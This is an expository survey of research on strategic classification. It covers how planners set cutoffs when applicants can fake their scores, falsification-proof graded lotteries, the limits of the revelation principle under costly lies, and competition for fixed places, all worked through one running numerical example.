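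A somewhat lower cutoff can also be easy for the planner to keep after seeing the reports. Under the naive cutoff, the planner was tempted to reject everyone who reported exactly 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.75, people who report exactly 0.75 have an average natural score of 0.625, so the planner wants to accept them. Reports below the cutoff are honest and all below 0.5, so the planner wants to reject those. In this example, the planner would want to keep any cutoff from 0.725 to 0.85, and Milli and colleagues show that such a range exists under fairly general conditions. However, the example assumes that everyone has the same faking cost.

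### When faking costs differ

Suppose half the participants pay 8 per unit of faking instead of 4. They will fake by at most 0.125, so at a cutoff of 0.85 only those with natural scores above 0.725 pass. Those with natural scores from 0.6 to 0.725 deserve a prize but do not get one. A cutoff of 0.725 would select exactly the right people from this half, but would let in people from the other half with natural scores as low as 0.475.

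Hu and colleagues show that this dilemma arises whenever the planner must apply one rule to everybody. Any sensible cutoff lies between the two groups' ideal cutoffs, so its only errors are admitting undeserving people from the group that fakes more easily and rejecting deserving people from the other. This happens even if the planner does not intend it and knows exactly how hard faking is for each group.

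A planner who counts only mistakes may have no reason to prefer one cutoff in the range over another. In the example, raising the cutoff from 0.725 towards 0.85 removes one undeserved prize for every deserving person it excludes, so the share of correct decisions stays the same. Hu and colleagues prove this for equally large groups with evenly spread scores and costs of faking proportional to distance. The choice of cutoff still affects who bears the mistakes. At the low end of the range they all favour the people who can fake easily, and at the high end they all hurt the people who cannot.

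A planner who counts surplus does have a preference, because mistakes about people close to 0.6 matter less. The best cutoff is the midpoint, 0.7875, which yields a surplus of about 0.078. Under this cutoff, every report between 0.6 and 0.6625 comes from an honest person with high faking costs, since anyone with low costs and the same natural score reports the cutoff instead. The planner can tell that these applicants deserve a prize but has to refuse them, because other people would start sending the same reports if it accepted them.

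*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) partly recovers the efficient algorithm for several groups with different separable costs, aiming to protect whichever group fares worst. The result requires an extra condition on how the groups' cost functions relate, which holds automatically only if there is one group or all groups have the same costs.

Milli and colleagues find that a higher cutoff widens the gap in social burden. If every change is κ times as burdensome for one group as for another and the groups are otherwise alike, the gap is κ − 1 times the better-off group's social burden. At a cutoff of 0.85, the social burden is 0.3125 for people whose burden per unit of change is 4 and 0.625 for people whose burden per unit is 8. Both rise with the cutoff.

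This measure probably overstates the gap. A person at 0.6 who pays 8 per unit would need to spend 2 to win a prize worth 1. They will forgo the prize and lose only 1, but the measure records a loss of 2. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that if the measure is instead what deserving people end up with, the disadvantaged group still does worse, but the gap does not necessarily grow with the cutoff.

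A gap can also arise when costs are equal. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that, among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. If a lender raises its cutoff to guard against faking, more Black borrowers who would repay therefore have to improve their scores. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the researchers assumed the cost of raising a score by a point.

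#### Subsidies

Hu and colleagues find that helping the group with higher faking costs can make everyone except the planner worse off. In their example, the disadvantaged group has higher faking costs, and its members deserve acceptance at a score of 0.3 instead of 0.4 because their natural scores understate their merit.

| | No subsidy | Best subsidy for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faking cost that the disadvantaged group pays | 100% | 55.8% |
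| Cutoff | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Mistakes in the advantaged group | Accepts undeserving people from 0.272 to 0.4 | None |
| Mistakes in the disadvantaged group | None | Rejects deserving people from 0.3 to 0.348 |

Without the subsidy, a strict cutoff would exclude too many deserving people from the disadvantaged group. The subsidy lets those people reach a higher cutoff, so the planner raises the cutoff to screen the advantaged group more strictly. This increase outweighs the subsidy, and nobody in either group gains. Under the example's cost function, a disadvantaged person at 0.35 spends about 0.47 to pass without the subsidy and 0.99 with it.

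Hu and colleagues present this as a possible outcome, not the usual one. In the running example, suppose the planner pays half the costs of the people who face 8 per unit and raises the cutoff from 0.7875 to 0.85. Those with natural scores between 0.6 and 0.725 benefit, and those between 0.725 and 0.85 lose. The harm comes entirely from the higher cutoff, so the planner can avoid it by promising not to raise the cutoff.

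The effect of a subsidy also depends on what it covers. In *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), the planner subsidises *recourse*, the steps by which a rejected applicant can become qualified, and leaves the cost of faking unchanged. Under some assumptions about the costs of recourse and faking, larger subsidies steadily increase the planner's payoff. They also reduce the disparities between groups that arise when the planner withholds advice on how to qualify.

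### When the effort is not wasted

So far, everything participants spend on raising their scores has been wasted. Suppose instead that the participants in the running example improve by as much as their scores rise, as students might by studying. With the cutoff at 0.85, everyone between 0.6 and 0.85 then becomes worth 0.85. Participants still spend 0.125, but the surplus is 0.11125 instead of 0.08.

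Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* when a planner can get people to put their effort into something useful. In their main example, a teacher sees only test and homework marks. A student can raise both marks by studying, raise the test mark by cheating, or raise the homework mark by looking up the answers online.

Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to both a student's test mark and homework mark, an hour of cheating adds 5 to the test alone, and an hour of looking up answers adds 5 to the homework alone. If the grade depends only on the test, the student gains more by cheating than by studying. If the two marks count equally, an hour of study adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of either shortcut adds 2.5, so the student studies. But if each shortcut adds 7 points an hour, half an hour of each raises both marks by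 3.5, which is more than an hour of study does, so no choice of weights makes studying the best way to raise the grade.

More generally, if people can shift effort from the desired activities to others and do at least as well on every feature and better on some, the planner cannot induce the desired effort. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the features is enough to induce it, and an efficient algorithm finds the weights. More elaborate rules do not help, at least if they never penalise someone for doing better on every feature.

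In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, students want the highest grade they can get, whereas someone facing a cutoff may stop working once they expect to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to cutoffs, and to people who do not fully understand the rule or the effects of their own actions.

All this assumes that the planner knows which actions help. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) prove in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that any procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement must solve a causal inference problem. For the school that admits children by the number of books at home, honest records would show the same link between books and achievement whether the books helped the children or educated parents merely tended to own them. The school should want parents to buy more books only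 if the books help. To find out whether they do, it would need an experiment or other evidence of what happens when the number of books in a home changes and nothing else does.

Shrivastava and colleagues make the problem much easier by assuming that a person who changes their features becomes as likely to succeed as people who had those features all along. They prove that, with one feature, the most accurate cutoff lies between the naive cutoff and the fully moved one, because some of the people who raise their feature to reach a lower cutoff become qualified by doing so. They also find that a planner who cannot estimate the improvement does better with the fully moved cutoff than with the naive one.

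The running example is consistent with the second finding. If all the effort is real, the surplus is 0.08 at a cutoff of 0.6 and 0.11125 at 0.85. The cutoff that maximizes surplus does not fall, because a higher cutoff also leads people to improve their features more.

The assumption about improvement is reasonable for coursework or professional training but wrong for the attic full of unread books. A planner cannot distinguish the two cases using the records available for estimating the model. Shrivastava and colleagues recommend the assumption for features that represent skills or substantive credentials.

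Even when people's effort is real, it remains a problem that meeting the cutoff is harder for some than for others. Milli and colleagues cite research on American universities that let both men and women pause the tenure clock after the birth of a child. The gap between men's and women's tenure rates grew, apparently because men got more research done during the pause.

### Do people respond this precisely?

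The cutoff of 0.85 works because everyone between 0.6 and 0.85 fakes by exactly enough to reach it and nobody else tries. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) gives three reasons to distrust models that rely on such exact behavior.

First, such models predict a spike of scores at the cutoff and an empty stretch just below it, but American credit scores from 2003 show neither at 620, a common cutoff for cheaper loans. Restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp are also smooth around the points where the site rounds to the next half star, even though restaurants can post fake reviews. New York's high school exit exams did have a spike at the pass mark, but teachers caused it by adjusting marks while grading. The spike disappeared after reforms in 2012 stopped this.

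The exam spike resembles the one that officials produced in Colombia. Exact responses seem most likely where the person changing the record knows the cutoff and can choose the score. Applicants who can only influence their score indirectly will often miss the cutoff. A smooth distribution of scores is therefore good evidence against exact best response, but it is not good evidence of honesty. The credit data are a weak test because lenders used different cutoffs and also looked at other information.

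The second objection concerns planners who keep refitting their rule to the latest reports. If everyone in the running example fakes exactly, such a planner can settle at any cutoff from 0.725 to 0.85. But if some people always report honestly, however few, no cutoff is stable. At cutoffs from 0.725 to 0.85, the planner sees truthful reports just above 0.6 from people it has rejected, and wants to accept them. At lower cutoffs, it wants to reject the people who faked to reach the cutoff.

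Third, planning for exact responses produces excessively strict cutoffs. Jagadeesan and colleagues compare the assumption that participants respond exactly with a broad class of alternatives, all of which rule out participants putting more into faking than acceptance is worth to them. Under weak conditions, the best cutoff assuming exact responses has a social burden at least as high as the best cutoff under any of the alternatives.

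The running example shows how much the wrong assumption can reduce the surplus. If half the population never fakes, a cutoff of 0.85 rejects all the honest people between 0.6 and 0.85, and the surplus is about 0.064. The naive cutoff of 0.6 gives exactly the same surplus. The best cutoff, 0.725, gives 0.072. Half is a plausible figure, given how few of the Danish applicants changed address.

Jagadeesan and colleagues instead propose *noisy response*, in which each person responds optimally to a slightly mistaken version of the rule. Some people overshoot the cutoff and others fall short, so the spike becomes a smooth hump. Stable rules exist again, and the best cutoff is less strict. The planner needs to know how large people's mistakes are and how much effort or money faking takes, but can estimate both by studying individuals before announcing any rule.

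Assuming random mistakes may not be the right correction if people err systematically. *Beyond Rational Illusion* draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people depart from rational choice under risk. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and exaggerate small probabilities. The paper describes two ways a cutoff set for rational fakers can then fail. In over-defence, people who would gain by faking do not try, and the raised cutoff rejects deserving applicants, like the honest half of the population above. In under-defence, people fake more than they rationally should.

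In the running example, overshooting 0.85 does no harm to the planner, because anyone who could rationally reach the cutoff passes anyway. Under-defence harms the planner only if people below 0.6 spend more on faking than the prize is worth, which might happen if they overrate their chances. The paper also uses loss aversion to argue in both directions, since people may dread the cost of faking or dread rejection. Without measurements from the population in question, a planner cannot tell from the theory whether to raise or lower the cutoff.

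*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models applicants who copy similar people whom the planner has accepted. An applicant's response then depends on whom she can see as well as on the rule, so the planner cannot calculate it from her features and costs alone. This seems plausible for loans and job applications, where the rule is obscure but applicants may have friends or colleagues who were accepted. The paper tests its method on simulated imitation, so it does not show how often people behave this way.

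Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to exploit Amazon's book recommendations. In such cases, they suggest starting at the naive cutoff and raising it gradually as knowledge of the rule spreads. Honest applicants would then not face the strictest cutoff while few people know how to fake, but the planner would still need a way to tell how far the knowledge had spread.

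## Rules under which no one gains by faking

In the running example, moving the cutoff to 0.85 rewards the right people, but a quarter of the population has to fake to reach it. A falsification-proof rule avoids this waste, and in this example it reduces the planner's surplus only slightly.

### Why truthful rules suffice when lying is free

According to the *revelation principle*, whatever a planner can achieve with some rule, it can also achieve with a rule that makes telling the truth everyone's best response. Suppose that under some rule people of type b do best by claiming to be type x. The planner can change the rule so that a report of b brings whatever a report of x used to bring. People of type b then get the same result by telling the truth. Once the planner has done this for every type, nobody has a reason to lie, because any result a lie could bring was already available under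 the old rule, where people did at least as well with the report they chose.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, credits the first version of the revelation principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973. Instead of searching through an unlimited number of conceivable procedures, a planner can first find the best truthful rule, which is a well-defined mathematical problem, and then translate it into a more realistic procedure.

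### A chain of lies

The last step of the argument fails when people differ in which lies they can tell. Suppose there are three types, A, B and C, and a planner wants to reward B and C but not A. A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, but A cannot pass as C. If the planner rewards only reports of C, then C tells the truth, B pretends to be C, and A gets nothing, as the planner wanted. No truthful rule can do this, because it would have to reward reports of B, and A would then get the reward by pretending to be B.

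*The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives an example in which faking costs money. A seller has a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten, and gains 20 if the buyer accepts it. The buyer wants any crate that isn't rotten but can judge only by appearance. With dyes and scents, the seller can make rotten produce look decent for 10, decent produce look fresh for 10, or rotten produce look fresh for 30. If the buyer accepts whatever looks decent or better, the seller will disguise rotten crates as decent. If the buyer accepts only what looks fresh, the seller will disguise decent crates as fresh and leave rotten ones as they are.

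The moved cutoff works in the same way. Going from a natural score of 0.45 to 0.65 costs 0.8, and so does going from 0.65 to 0.85. Either is worth doing for a prize worth 1. Going from 0.45 to 0.85 costs 1.6, which is more than the prize is worth.

A truthful rule can still achieve part of what the buyer wants by accepting some crates at random. Suppose the buyer accepts every crate reported as fresh, a random half of those reported as decent and none reported as rotten. Passing off a rotten crate as decent then gains the seller 10 on average and costs 10, and so does passing off a decent crate as fresh. The seller has no reason to fake anything, but the buyer turns away half of the decent crates.

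### When the principle survives

The problem requires a chain of two lies, so it cannot arise with only two types. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) show in *Test Design under Falsification* that with two possible scores, a planner still loses nothing by requiring honesty.

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) works out when the principle holds with more types, if every lie either carries no penalty or is impossible. Its *nested range condition* requires that if a can pass as b, and b can pass as x, then a can pass as x. This is enough because, under the rewritten rule, a report of b brings what a report of x used to bring, so the only people newly tempted to lie are those who can pass as b. Under the condition, they could already pass as x and chose not to.

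Some settings meet the condition, such as an online market Kephart mentions, where people can pretend to arrive later than they did but not earlier. Anyone who can pretend to arrive at noon can also pretend to arrive at any later time. But the condition fails where people can exaggerate only up to a limit, and a paper co-authored by Wittman (2001) suggests it may be too restrictive.

The requirement is even stricter when misreporting is costly and the planner cannot use money. Kephart proves that if participant b can pass as x at any finite cost, then passing as b must cost participant a at least as much as passing as x. Any cost that rises with distance violates this, because imitating a near neighbour costs less than imitating someone far away. The principle therefore fails for nearly all the cost functions that researchers use for this problem.

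Kephart finds that if the planner can charge or pay participants, the principle holds whenever a direct lie costs no more than the same lie told in two steps. The running example meets this condition. The planner could charge winners a fee of 1 at a score of 0.6, falling by 4 per unit of score to zero at 0.85. Everyone would then report honestly, the right people would win, and the planner would collect the 0.125 per head that participants waste on faking under the moved cutoff. The principle therefore fails partly because the planner allocates without prices.

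The economist Roland Strausz has proposed another way to save the principle. The planner first asks people to report their true type, which takes them no effort, and then tells them which evidence to produce. If producing the evidence counts as part of what the planner imposes, the first report is truthful. In the running example, the planner would ask for the natural score and then instruct anyone at 0.65 to fake a score of 0.85. Kephart points out that this is little help to a planner who does not yet know what each type should fake. Finding that out is NP-hard in general.

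### A limit on how fast the odds can rise

Truthful rules are no longer guaranteed to be the best, so the planner has to find the best truthful rule and work out what is lost by using it. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) do this for a single score.

As before, α(t) is the chance of a prize for reporting t, and c(t|s) is what that report costs someone with a natural score of s. Nobody gains by faking if, for every pair of scores,

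α(t) − α(s) ≤ c(t|s).

Two people's odds may therefore differ by no more than the cost to the person with worse odds of imitating the other. Perez-Richet and Skreta credit a colleague, Ricardo Alonso, with another interpretation, in which a planner worried about inequality uses this cost to limit how unequally the rule may treat any two people.

A cutoff always breaks this limit. With a cutoff at 0.6, the chance of receiving the resource jumps from 0 to 1 between scores of 0.59 and 0.6, and a participant can fake that difference in score at a cost of 0.04. A cutoff anywhere else creates the same jump. A falsification-proof rule has to raise the chance gradually, in the running example by at most 4 per unit of score, so going from 0 to 1 takes at least 0.25 of the scale.

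### Where to put the climb

Perez-Richet and Skreta call the range over which the odds rise the *growth interval*. Shifting this interval slightly to the left improves the chances of everyone in it by the same small amount and affects nobody else. The planner gains from the shift if the people in the interval are worth more than 0.6 on average and loses if they are worth less, so at the best position their average worth is exactly 0.6. Natural scores in the example are evenly spread, so the interval must be centred on 0.6, and it runs from 0.475 to 0.725.

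The best falsification-proof rule gives no prize below 0.475 and a certain prize above 0.725. In between, the chance of a prize rises by 4 percentage points for each 0.01, so it is 10% at 0.5, 50% at 0.6, and 90% at 0.7. After the reports are in, the planner could run this lottery by drawing a random cutoff between 0.475 and 0.725 for each participant and rewarding those whose reports exceed their cutoffs.

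This also makes the surplus easy to calculate. If exactly the people with scores above x received prizes, the surplus would be 0.08 − (x − 0.6)²/2. Averaging this over all x between 0.475 and 0.725 gives 0.0774, which is 3.3% below the maximum.

| Rule | Share receiving a prize | Spent on faking | Participants' total payoff | Allocative surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive cutoff, 0.6 | 65% | 0.125 | 0.525 | 0.0488 |
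| Cutoff at 0.725 | 52.5% | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.0722 |
| Moved cutoff, 0.85 | 40% | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.08 |
| Graded lottery, 0.475 to 0.725 | 40% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.0774 |

The lottery gives participants as much as the cutoff of 0.725 does, and gives the planner more. It needs no more prizes than the moved cutoff. However, about 3% of the population deserve a prize and miss out, and as many get one without deserving it. A planner who counts only correct decisions would score the lottery at 93.75% and the moved cutoff at 100%.

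If the faking cost is low, the odds of getting a prize may not be able to rise all the way from 0 to 1. In the example, the widest interval with an average surplus of zero runs from 0.2 to 1, and the odds cannot make the full rise within it if the faking cost is below 1.25 per unit. The planner must then either give the lowest scores some chance of a prize or give the highest scores less than certainty. Here it should keep the odds at zero for the lowest scores and below 1 for the highest, because without any information it would keep all the prizes. A planner who would give everyone a prize without any information should instead guarantee a prize to the highest scores and give even the lowest some chance.

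Making faking easier therefore helps some participants and hurts others. If the cost of faking were 2 per unit instead of 4, the climb would run from 0.35 to 0.85. People between 0.35 and 0.6 would gain and those between 0.6 and 0.85 would lose, although nobody fakes under either rule. Once the cost is below 1.25 per unit, lowering it further hurts everyone who has any chance.

### Costs that bend

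The cost in the running example is proportional to distance. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the best honest rule is quite different when the cost is not proportional.

A cost is *convex* if each further unit of faking adds more to it than the last, as when a student memorises the answers to harder and harder test questions. The limit on the odds then binds between neighbours, and the best rule is a straight line whose slope is the cost per unit of the first bit of faking. If that cost is close to zero, the line is nearly flat.

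Suppose the cost were 16(t − s)². As before, nobody would fake by more than 0.25. But raising a score by 0.01 would cost only 0.0016, so the odds could rise by no more than that between scores 0.01 apart, or by 0.16 over the entire scale. This limit shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller, so the only falsification-proof rule gives everyone the same odds. Under such a rule, the planner does best by keeping all the prizes, which yields no surplus. The moved cutoff of 0.85 would still achieve the full surplus of 0.08.

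A cost is *concave* if each further unit of faking costs less than the last, as with software that cheats on emissions tests, which costs a lot to develop but little more to use heavily. With a concave cost, the best rule is S-shaped. The chance of a prize rises slowly at first, steeply around the threshold of 0.6 and slowly again at the top, which brings the rule closer to the ideal step. Suppose the cost were 2√(t − s), so that 0.25 is again the most anyone would fake. A participant at 0.58 would have a 30% chance of a prize and one at 0.62 a 70% chance, compared with 42% and 58% under the straight-line rule. The planner would lose 2% of the surplus instead of 3.3%.

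To find the S-shape, Perez-Richet and Skreta turned the planner's problem into one of *optimal transport*, which looks for the cheapest way to move a mass from one set of places to another. Here the places are scores, and the odds of a prize at each score are the local price of a good. The planner wants high prices at deserving scores and low prices at undeserving ones. But if the prices at two places differ by more than the cost of shipping, producers at the low-price place will ship their goods to the other, just as participants fake when the odds differ by more than the cost of faking. The best odds are the prices that correspond to the cheapest shipping plan.

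For a concave cost, the plan with the lowest total cost pairs scores from the inside out (0.59 with 0.61, 0.5 with 0.7, and so on), because one long move and one short one cost less than two of medium length. In each pair, the odds differ by the cost of faking from the lower score to the higher. If scores were not evenly spread, the pairs would not be symmetrical, and the planner would match each undeserving score with the deserving one that makes the average surplus between them zero. The planner therefore needs to know how natural scores are distributed to draw the curve at all when costs are concave, whereas with convex costs the distribution affects only the position of the line.

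The evidence on real faking costs is fairly encouraging for falsification-proof rules, because the costs of the false addresses in Denmark and the copied questionnaires in Colombia were mostly fixed. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) show in their *Online Appendix* that a fixed cost lets the odds jump at the threshold by the amount of that cost. If everyone in the running example had to spend 0.5 to fake at all, plus the usual 4 per unit, the odds could rise to 25% just below 0.6, jump to 75% there and reach 100% at 0.6625. The surplus would be 0.0797. With a fixed cost of 1 or more, the naive cutoff would be falsification-proof.

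Penalties may not deter small lies. If both the chance of detection and the fine grow with the size of a lie, the expected penalty is convex and may be very small for small lies.

### What honesty costs and who gains

Perez-Richet and Skreta compare the best honest rule with the rule that maximises surplus when faking is allowed, for faking costs that are proportional or concave. They define the *price of honesty* as the share of surplus the planner loses by using the honest rule, and the *value of honesty* as the percentage by which that rule raises participants' total payoff. In the running example, the price is 3.3% and the value is 45%, because the total payoff rises from 0.275 to 0.4.

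They also prove that no participant is worse off under the honest rule, whatever their natural score. With the moved cutoff, someone at 0.65 wins for certain, but faking lowers their payoff by 0.8, to 0.2. Under the lottery, the same person has a 70% chance of winning without faking, for an expected payoff of 0.7. Someone at 0.5 goes from no chance of winning to a 10% chance. People above 0.85 win for certain without faking under both rules.

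The paper's own illustration has natural scores spread evenly from −3 to 2 and a threshold of 0. This is the running example stretched by a factor of five, and the same 40% of participants deserve a prize, so the results are comparable.

| Faking cost | Price of honesty | Value of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional, 4 per unit (running example) | 3.3% | 45% |
| Proportional, 2.5 per unit | 8.3% | 100% |
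| Concave (the paper's first cost function) | 6.25% | 144% |
| More concave (the paper's second cost function) | 4.4% | 209% |

In the last three rows, someone exactly at the threshold would be just willing to fake the highest possible score. Every deserving participant then has to fake that score under the surplus-maximising rule, so honesty is worth the most to them, and the figures of 144% and 209% are peaks. Both the loss from requiring honesty and the value of honesty to deserving participants are smaller in the running example because faking is harder there.

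As costs become more concave, the price of honesty can fall arbitrarily close to zero. The value can grow without limit if participants can fake far enough to get from the threshold to the top. In the running example they can't, and people above 0.85 never needed to fake, so the value could not exceed 167% whatever the shape of the cost.

These percentages have different bases, and a planner cannot weigh one against the other without deciding how much participants' welfare matters. They also compare the honest rule with a rule that is especially hard on participants because the planner has raised the cutoff to counter faking. The honest lottery gives participants more than that rule does, but less than the total payoff of 0.525 they had under the naive cutoff.

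### When honesty is best outright

A planner who cares only about surplus will choose the moved cutoff over the lottery. Compared with that cutoff, the lottery lowers the planner's surplus by 0.0026 and raises participants' welfare by 0.125. If the planner values a unit of participants' welfare at more than about 2% of a unit of surplus, the lottery is better than every cutoff, even one lowered for the participants' benefit.

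The lottery is not necessarily the best of all possible rules, so Perez-Richet and Skreta look for conditions under which no other rule does better. Their planner puts a weight ζ on participants' welfare and a weight ξ on the harm that faking does to everyone else, measured by the faking cost. Caring about participants makes the planner willing to reward people with lower scores, so the threshold falls to the score where worth equals the value of keeping the prize minus ζ. The paper's *honesty condition* holds if faking from this score to the score where worth equals the value of keeping the prize plus ξ costs at least as much as the prize is worth. The best honest rule is then the best of all rules.

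In the running example, the two thresholds are 0.6 − ζ and 0.6 + ξ. Moving from one to the other costs 4(ζ + ξ), so the theorem applies once the weights ζ and ξ add up to 0.25. If the planner cares only about outside harm, the lottery stays where it was. If the planner puts the entire 0.25 on participants' welfare, the lottery moves down to between 0.225 and 0.475, and 65% of people receive a prize.

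The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since half that weight is enough in this example. If the planner cares only about outside harm and lets someone on the climb fake their way to the top of it, faking uses up exactly what that person gains from better odds, so they are no better or worse off. For each unit of extra odds, the planner gains the person's surplus, s − 0.6, and loses ξ. Nobody on the climb has a surplus above 0.125, so once ξ reaches 0.125 the planner gains nothing by letting anyone fake. The same holds whenever the two weights add up to 0.125. At lower weights, the best rule leaves some faking by people near the top of the climb.

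The condition is easier to meet when faking costs are higher or when score is less strongly linked to worth. If a one-point difference in score corresponded to half as large a difference in worth, the planner would lose less by misallocating a prize, and half the weight would be enough to meet the condition. The theorem does not cover convex costs, under which rules that keep everyone honest can perform very badly.

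A weight of 0.125 is not trivial in the example, where the best possible recipient brings the planner a surplus of only 0.4, but whether it is large depends on the setting. In their slides, *Fraud-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta give reasons why outside harm might deserve a large weight, though these don't determine a value for ξ. A procedure that rewards manipulation is hard to defend in public. Boston and Chicago both dropped a school assignment procedure, citing its vulnerability to manipulation, although parents there misreported their preferences rather than their features. Boston's school planners also argued that a strategy-proof procedure reduces the harm to parents who do not strategise well. Faking can also erode public trust, as it may have done with organ donation in Germany.

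### When faking serves the planner

Perez-Richet and Skreta proved in 2022 that when a planner cares only about surplus, the best rules make some deserving participants fake. They call this *productive falsification*. It raises the chance that people the planner wants to reward will receive the resource, without raising anyone else's. Their results apply when one large fake costs no more than two smaller ones that add up to it. The three cases are shown here with the numbers from the running example.

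- At 2.5 per unit or more, the moved cutoff rewards exactly the right people.
- Between 1.25 and 2.5, that cutoff would lie beyond the end of the scale. The planner sets the standard at the top score of 1 and lets all the deserving fake it. To stop undeserving people from doing the same, it gives some of them a chance of a prize for an honest report.
- Below 1.25, the planner also has to withhold some prizes from people who reach the top score. Otherwise people with very low scores would have to receive prizes as well.

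At a cost of 2, for instance, the planner would offer honest reporters a chance that rises from 0 at a score of 0.5 to 20% just below 0.6. The surplus would be 0.0797, while the best honest rule would yield 0.0696, about 13% less. Participants' total payoff would be 0.25 instead of 0.4.

Participants' total payoff can fall or rise as faking becomes harder. Under the surplus-maximising rule, it is 0.4 when faking costs 1.25 per unit, 0.2 at 2.5 and 0.275 at 4. In the middle range, a higher cost lets the planner offer worse odds for honest reports, while deserving participants still have to fake to reach the top.

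Productive falsification can be awkward in practice. A regulator who applied it to vehicle emissions would set a test standard stricter than the one it wanted and count on the makers of acceptable cars to cheat. In the two lower-cost cases, productive falsification also depends on how people break ties. Under the rule for a cost of 2, someone at 0.55 and someone at 0.65 are indifferent between reporting honestly and faking a score of 1, but the planner needs the first to be honest and the second to cheat. The planner can make faking strictly better for the second by cutting the odds for honest reports above 0.6, but the first stays indifferent unless the planner gives up a little more surplus.

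The graded lottery has a similar weakness, but it is easier to fix. Everyone whose true score is between 0.475 and 0.725 is indifferent between reporting it honestly and faking a score of 0.725. If they all faked, the outcome would be the same as under a cutoff at 0.725. A planner can avoid this by raising the odds by 3.9 per unit instead of 4. Honesty is then strictly better, and the surplus falls only from 0.0774 to 0.0773.

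It is harder for the planner to commit to the lottery. Because everyone reports honestly, the planner can see that an applicant at 0.7 who lost the draw deserves a prize and that a winner at 0.5 does not, and it will want to correct both outcomes. If participants expect this, they will treat the rule as a cutoff at 0.6 and fake. In the spirit of the 2022 paper, a separate body could instead collect the scores, run the lottery and pass on only a recommendation to approve or reject. The people it approves are worth more than 0.6 on average and those it rejects less, so a planner who sees only the recommendation has no reason to overrule it.

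### If faking costs differ

So far we have assumed that everyone has the same faking cost and that the planner knows it. In their online appendix, Perez-Richet and Skreta let costs differ in ways the planner cannot observe, and let people value the prize differently. Someone who values the prize at 2 is as ready to fake as someone who values it at 1 and has half the faking cost. The planner cannot sort people by asking about their costs or values, since everyone would give whichever answer brought the best odds of getting the prize. A rule under which no one gains by faking must therefore deter the person whose faking cost is lowest relative to the value they place on the prize, and it treats everyone else as if they had that same ratio.

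The planner needs to know only the lowest cost of faking that any participant faces, not how many people are willing to fake. Suppose faking costs half the participants 8 per unit and the other half 4. The same lottery still yields 0.0774, compared with 0.078 for the best single cutoff. Unlike the cutoff, it gives two people with the same natural score the same odds, whatever faking would cost them. If half the population would never fake, the lottery again yields 0.0774, while the best cutoff yields only 0.072.

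A falsification-proof rule works badly when a few people can fake much more easily than the rest. Suppose faking costs 10% of participants only 2 per unit. To deter them, the planner would have to halve the slope for everyone, which lowers the surplus to 0.0696. If the planner keeps the original lottery and tolerates the faking, every one of these participants above 0.225 gets a prize, but the surplus is slightly higher, at 0.0706. On surplus alone, deterring all faking is worthwhile here only if such participants make up more than about 11.5% of the population. Real populations may always include someone who can fake at almost no cost, such as a student whose uncle lives next door to the school, and a strictly falsification-proof rule would then have to be almost flat.

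If the planner can tell groups apart by something nobody can fake, such as date of birth, it can give each group its own lottery with its own slope. In a group whose members find faking hard, the chance of winning can then rise steeply with the score, almost like a cutoff, even if another group finds faking easy. But this treats people with the same score differently, which the law may not allow.

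### If there are several features

The 2026 paper takes the score as given and assumes that people with higher natural scores are worth more to the planner on average. Most planners build the score from several features, and how they build it affects how steeply the allocation can rise with the score without anyone gaining by faking.

Under the weighted total discussed earlier, where feature j has weight wⱼ and costs αⱼ per unit to fake, the odds can rise by at most the smallest αⱼ/wⱼ for each unit of the total. The feature that is cheapest to exploit therefore again limits the slope for everybody. If a planner has one feature with weight 1 that costs 4 per unit to fake, adding a second with the same weight that costs 1 lowers the permitted slope from 4 to 1. The second feature would have to be very informative about people's worth to justify that. The planner might do better to give it a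 weight of 1/4, so that raising the total through it would also cost 4 per unit and the slope could stay at 4.

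## Competition for a fixed number of places

A school with 100 seats has to turn away the applicant ranked 101st, however good she is. When the number of places is fixed, the cutoff is the lowest score that wins a place, rather than a score the planner chooses. It goes up when other applicants raise their scores by misreporting their features.

### A cutoff that rises by itself

Suppose the planner in the running example has places for 40% of participants and gives them to the people with the highest reported scores. If everyone is honest, the lowest winning score is 0.6. But if participants expect a cutoff of 0.6, everyone with a natural score above 0.35 is willing to reach it, so 65% of participants compete for places that only 40% can get. Those who report exactly 0.6 lose, and would have done better to report a little more. The same problem arises at any cutoff below 0.85, because more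 people are willing to reach it than there are places. At 0.85, only people with natural scores above 0.6 are willing to reach the cutoff, and they fill the places exactly.

The cutoff moves here as it did with unlimited prizes, but competition sets it, so the planner no longer needs to know the faking cost to find it. The 0.125 that participants spend on faking is wasted, because the same people would win if nobody faked. But anyone between 0.6 and 0.85 who stopped faking alone would lose their place.

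Competition can't raise the cutoff above the maximum score. If faking cost 2 per unit, about 45% of participants would report the maximum, and the planner would have to draw lots among them. Each would have an 89% chance of getting a place, including some whose natural scores are as low as 0.55.

Sahoo and Wager (2022), in *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, model how a cutoff might settle over time. Each year, applicants respond to the previous year's cutoff, and the college then sets a new one that fills its places. The cutoff may swing up and down before it settles. As motivation, they cite the 75th percentile of mathematics SAT scores among students admitted to leading American colleges, which rose steadily between 1986 and 2003. The model would predict this rise, but growing numbers of good applicants could also explain it.

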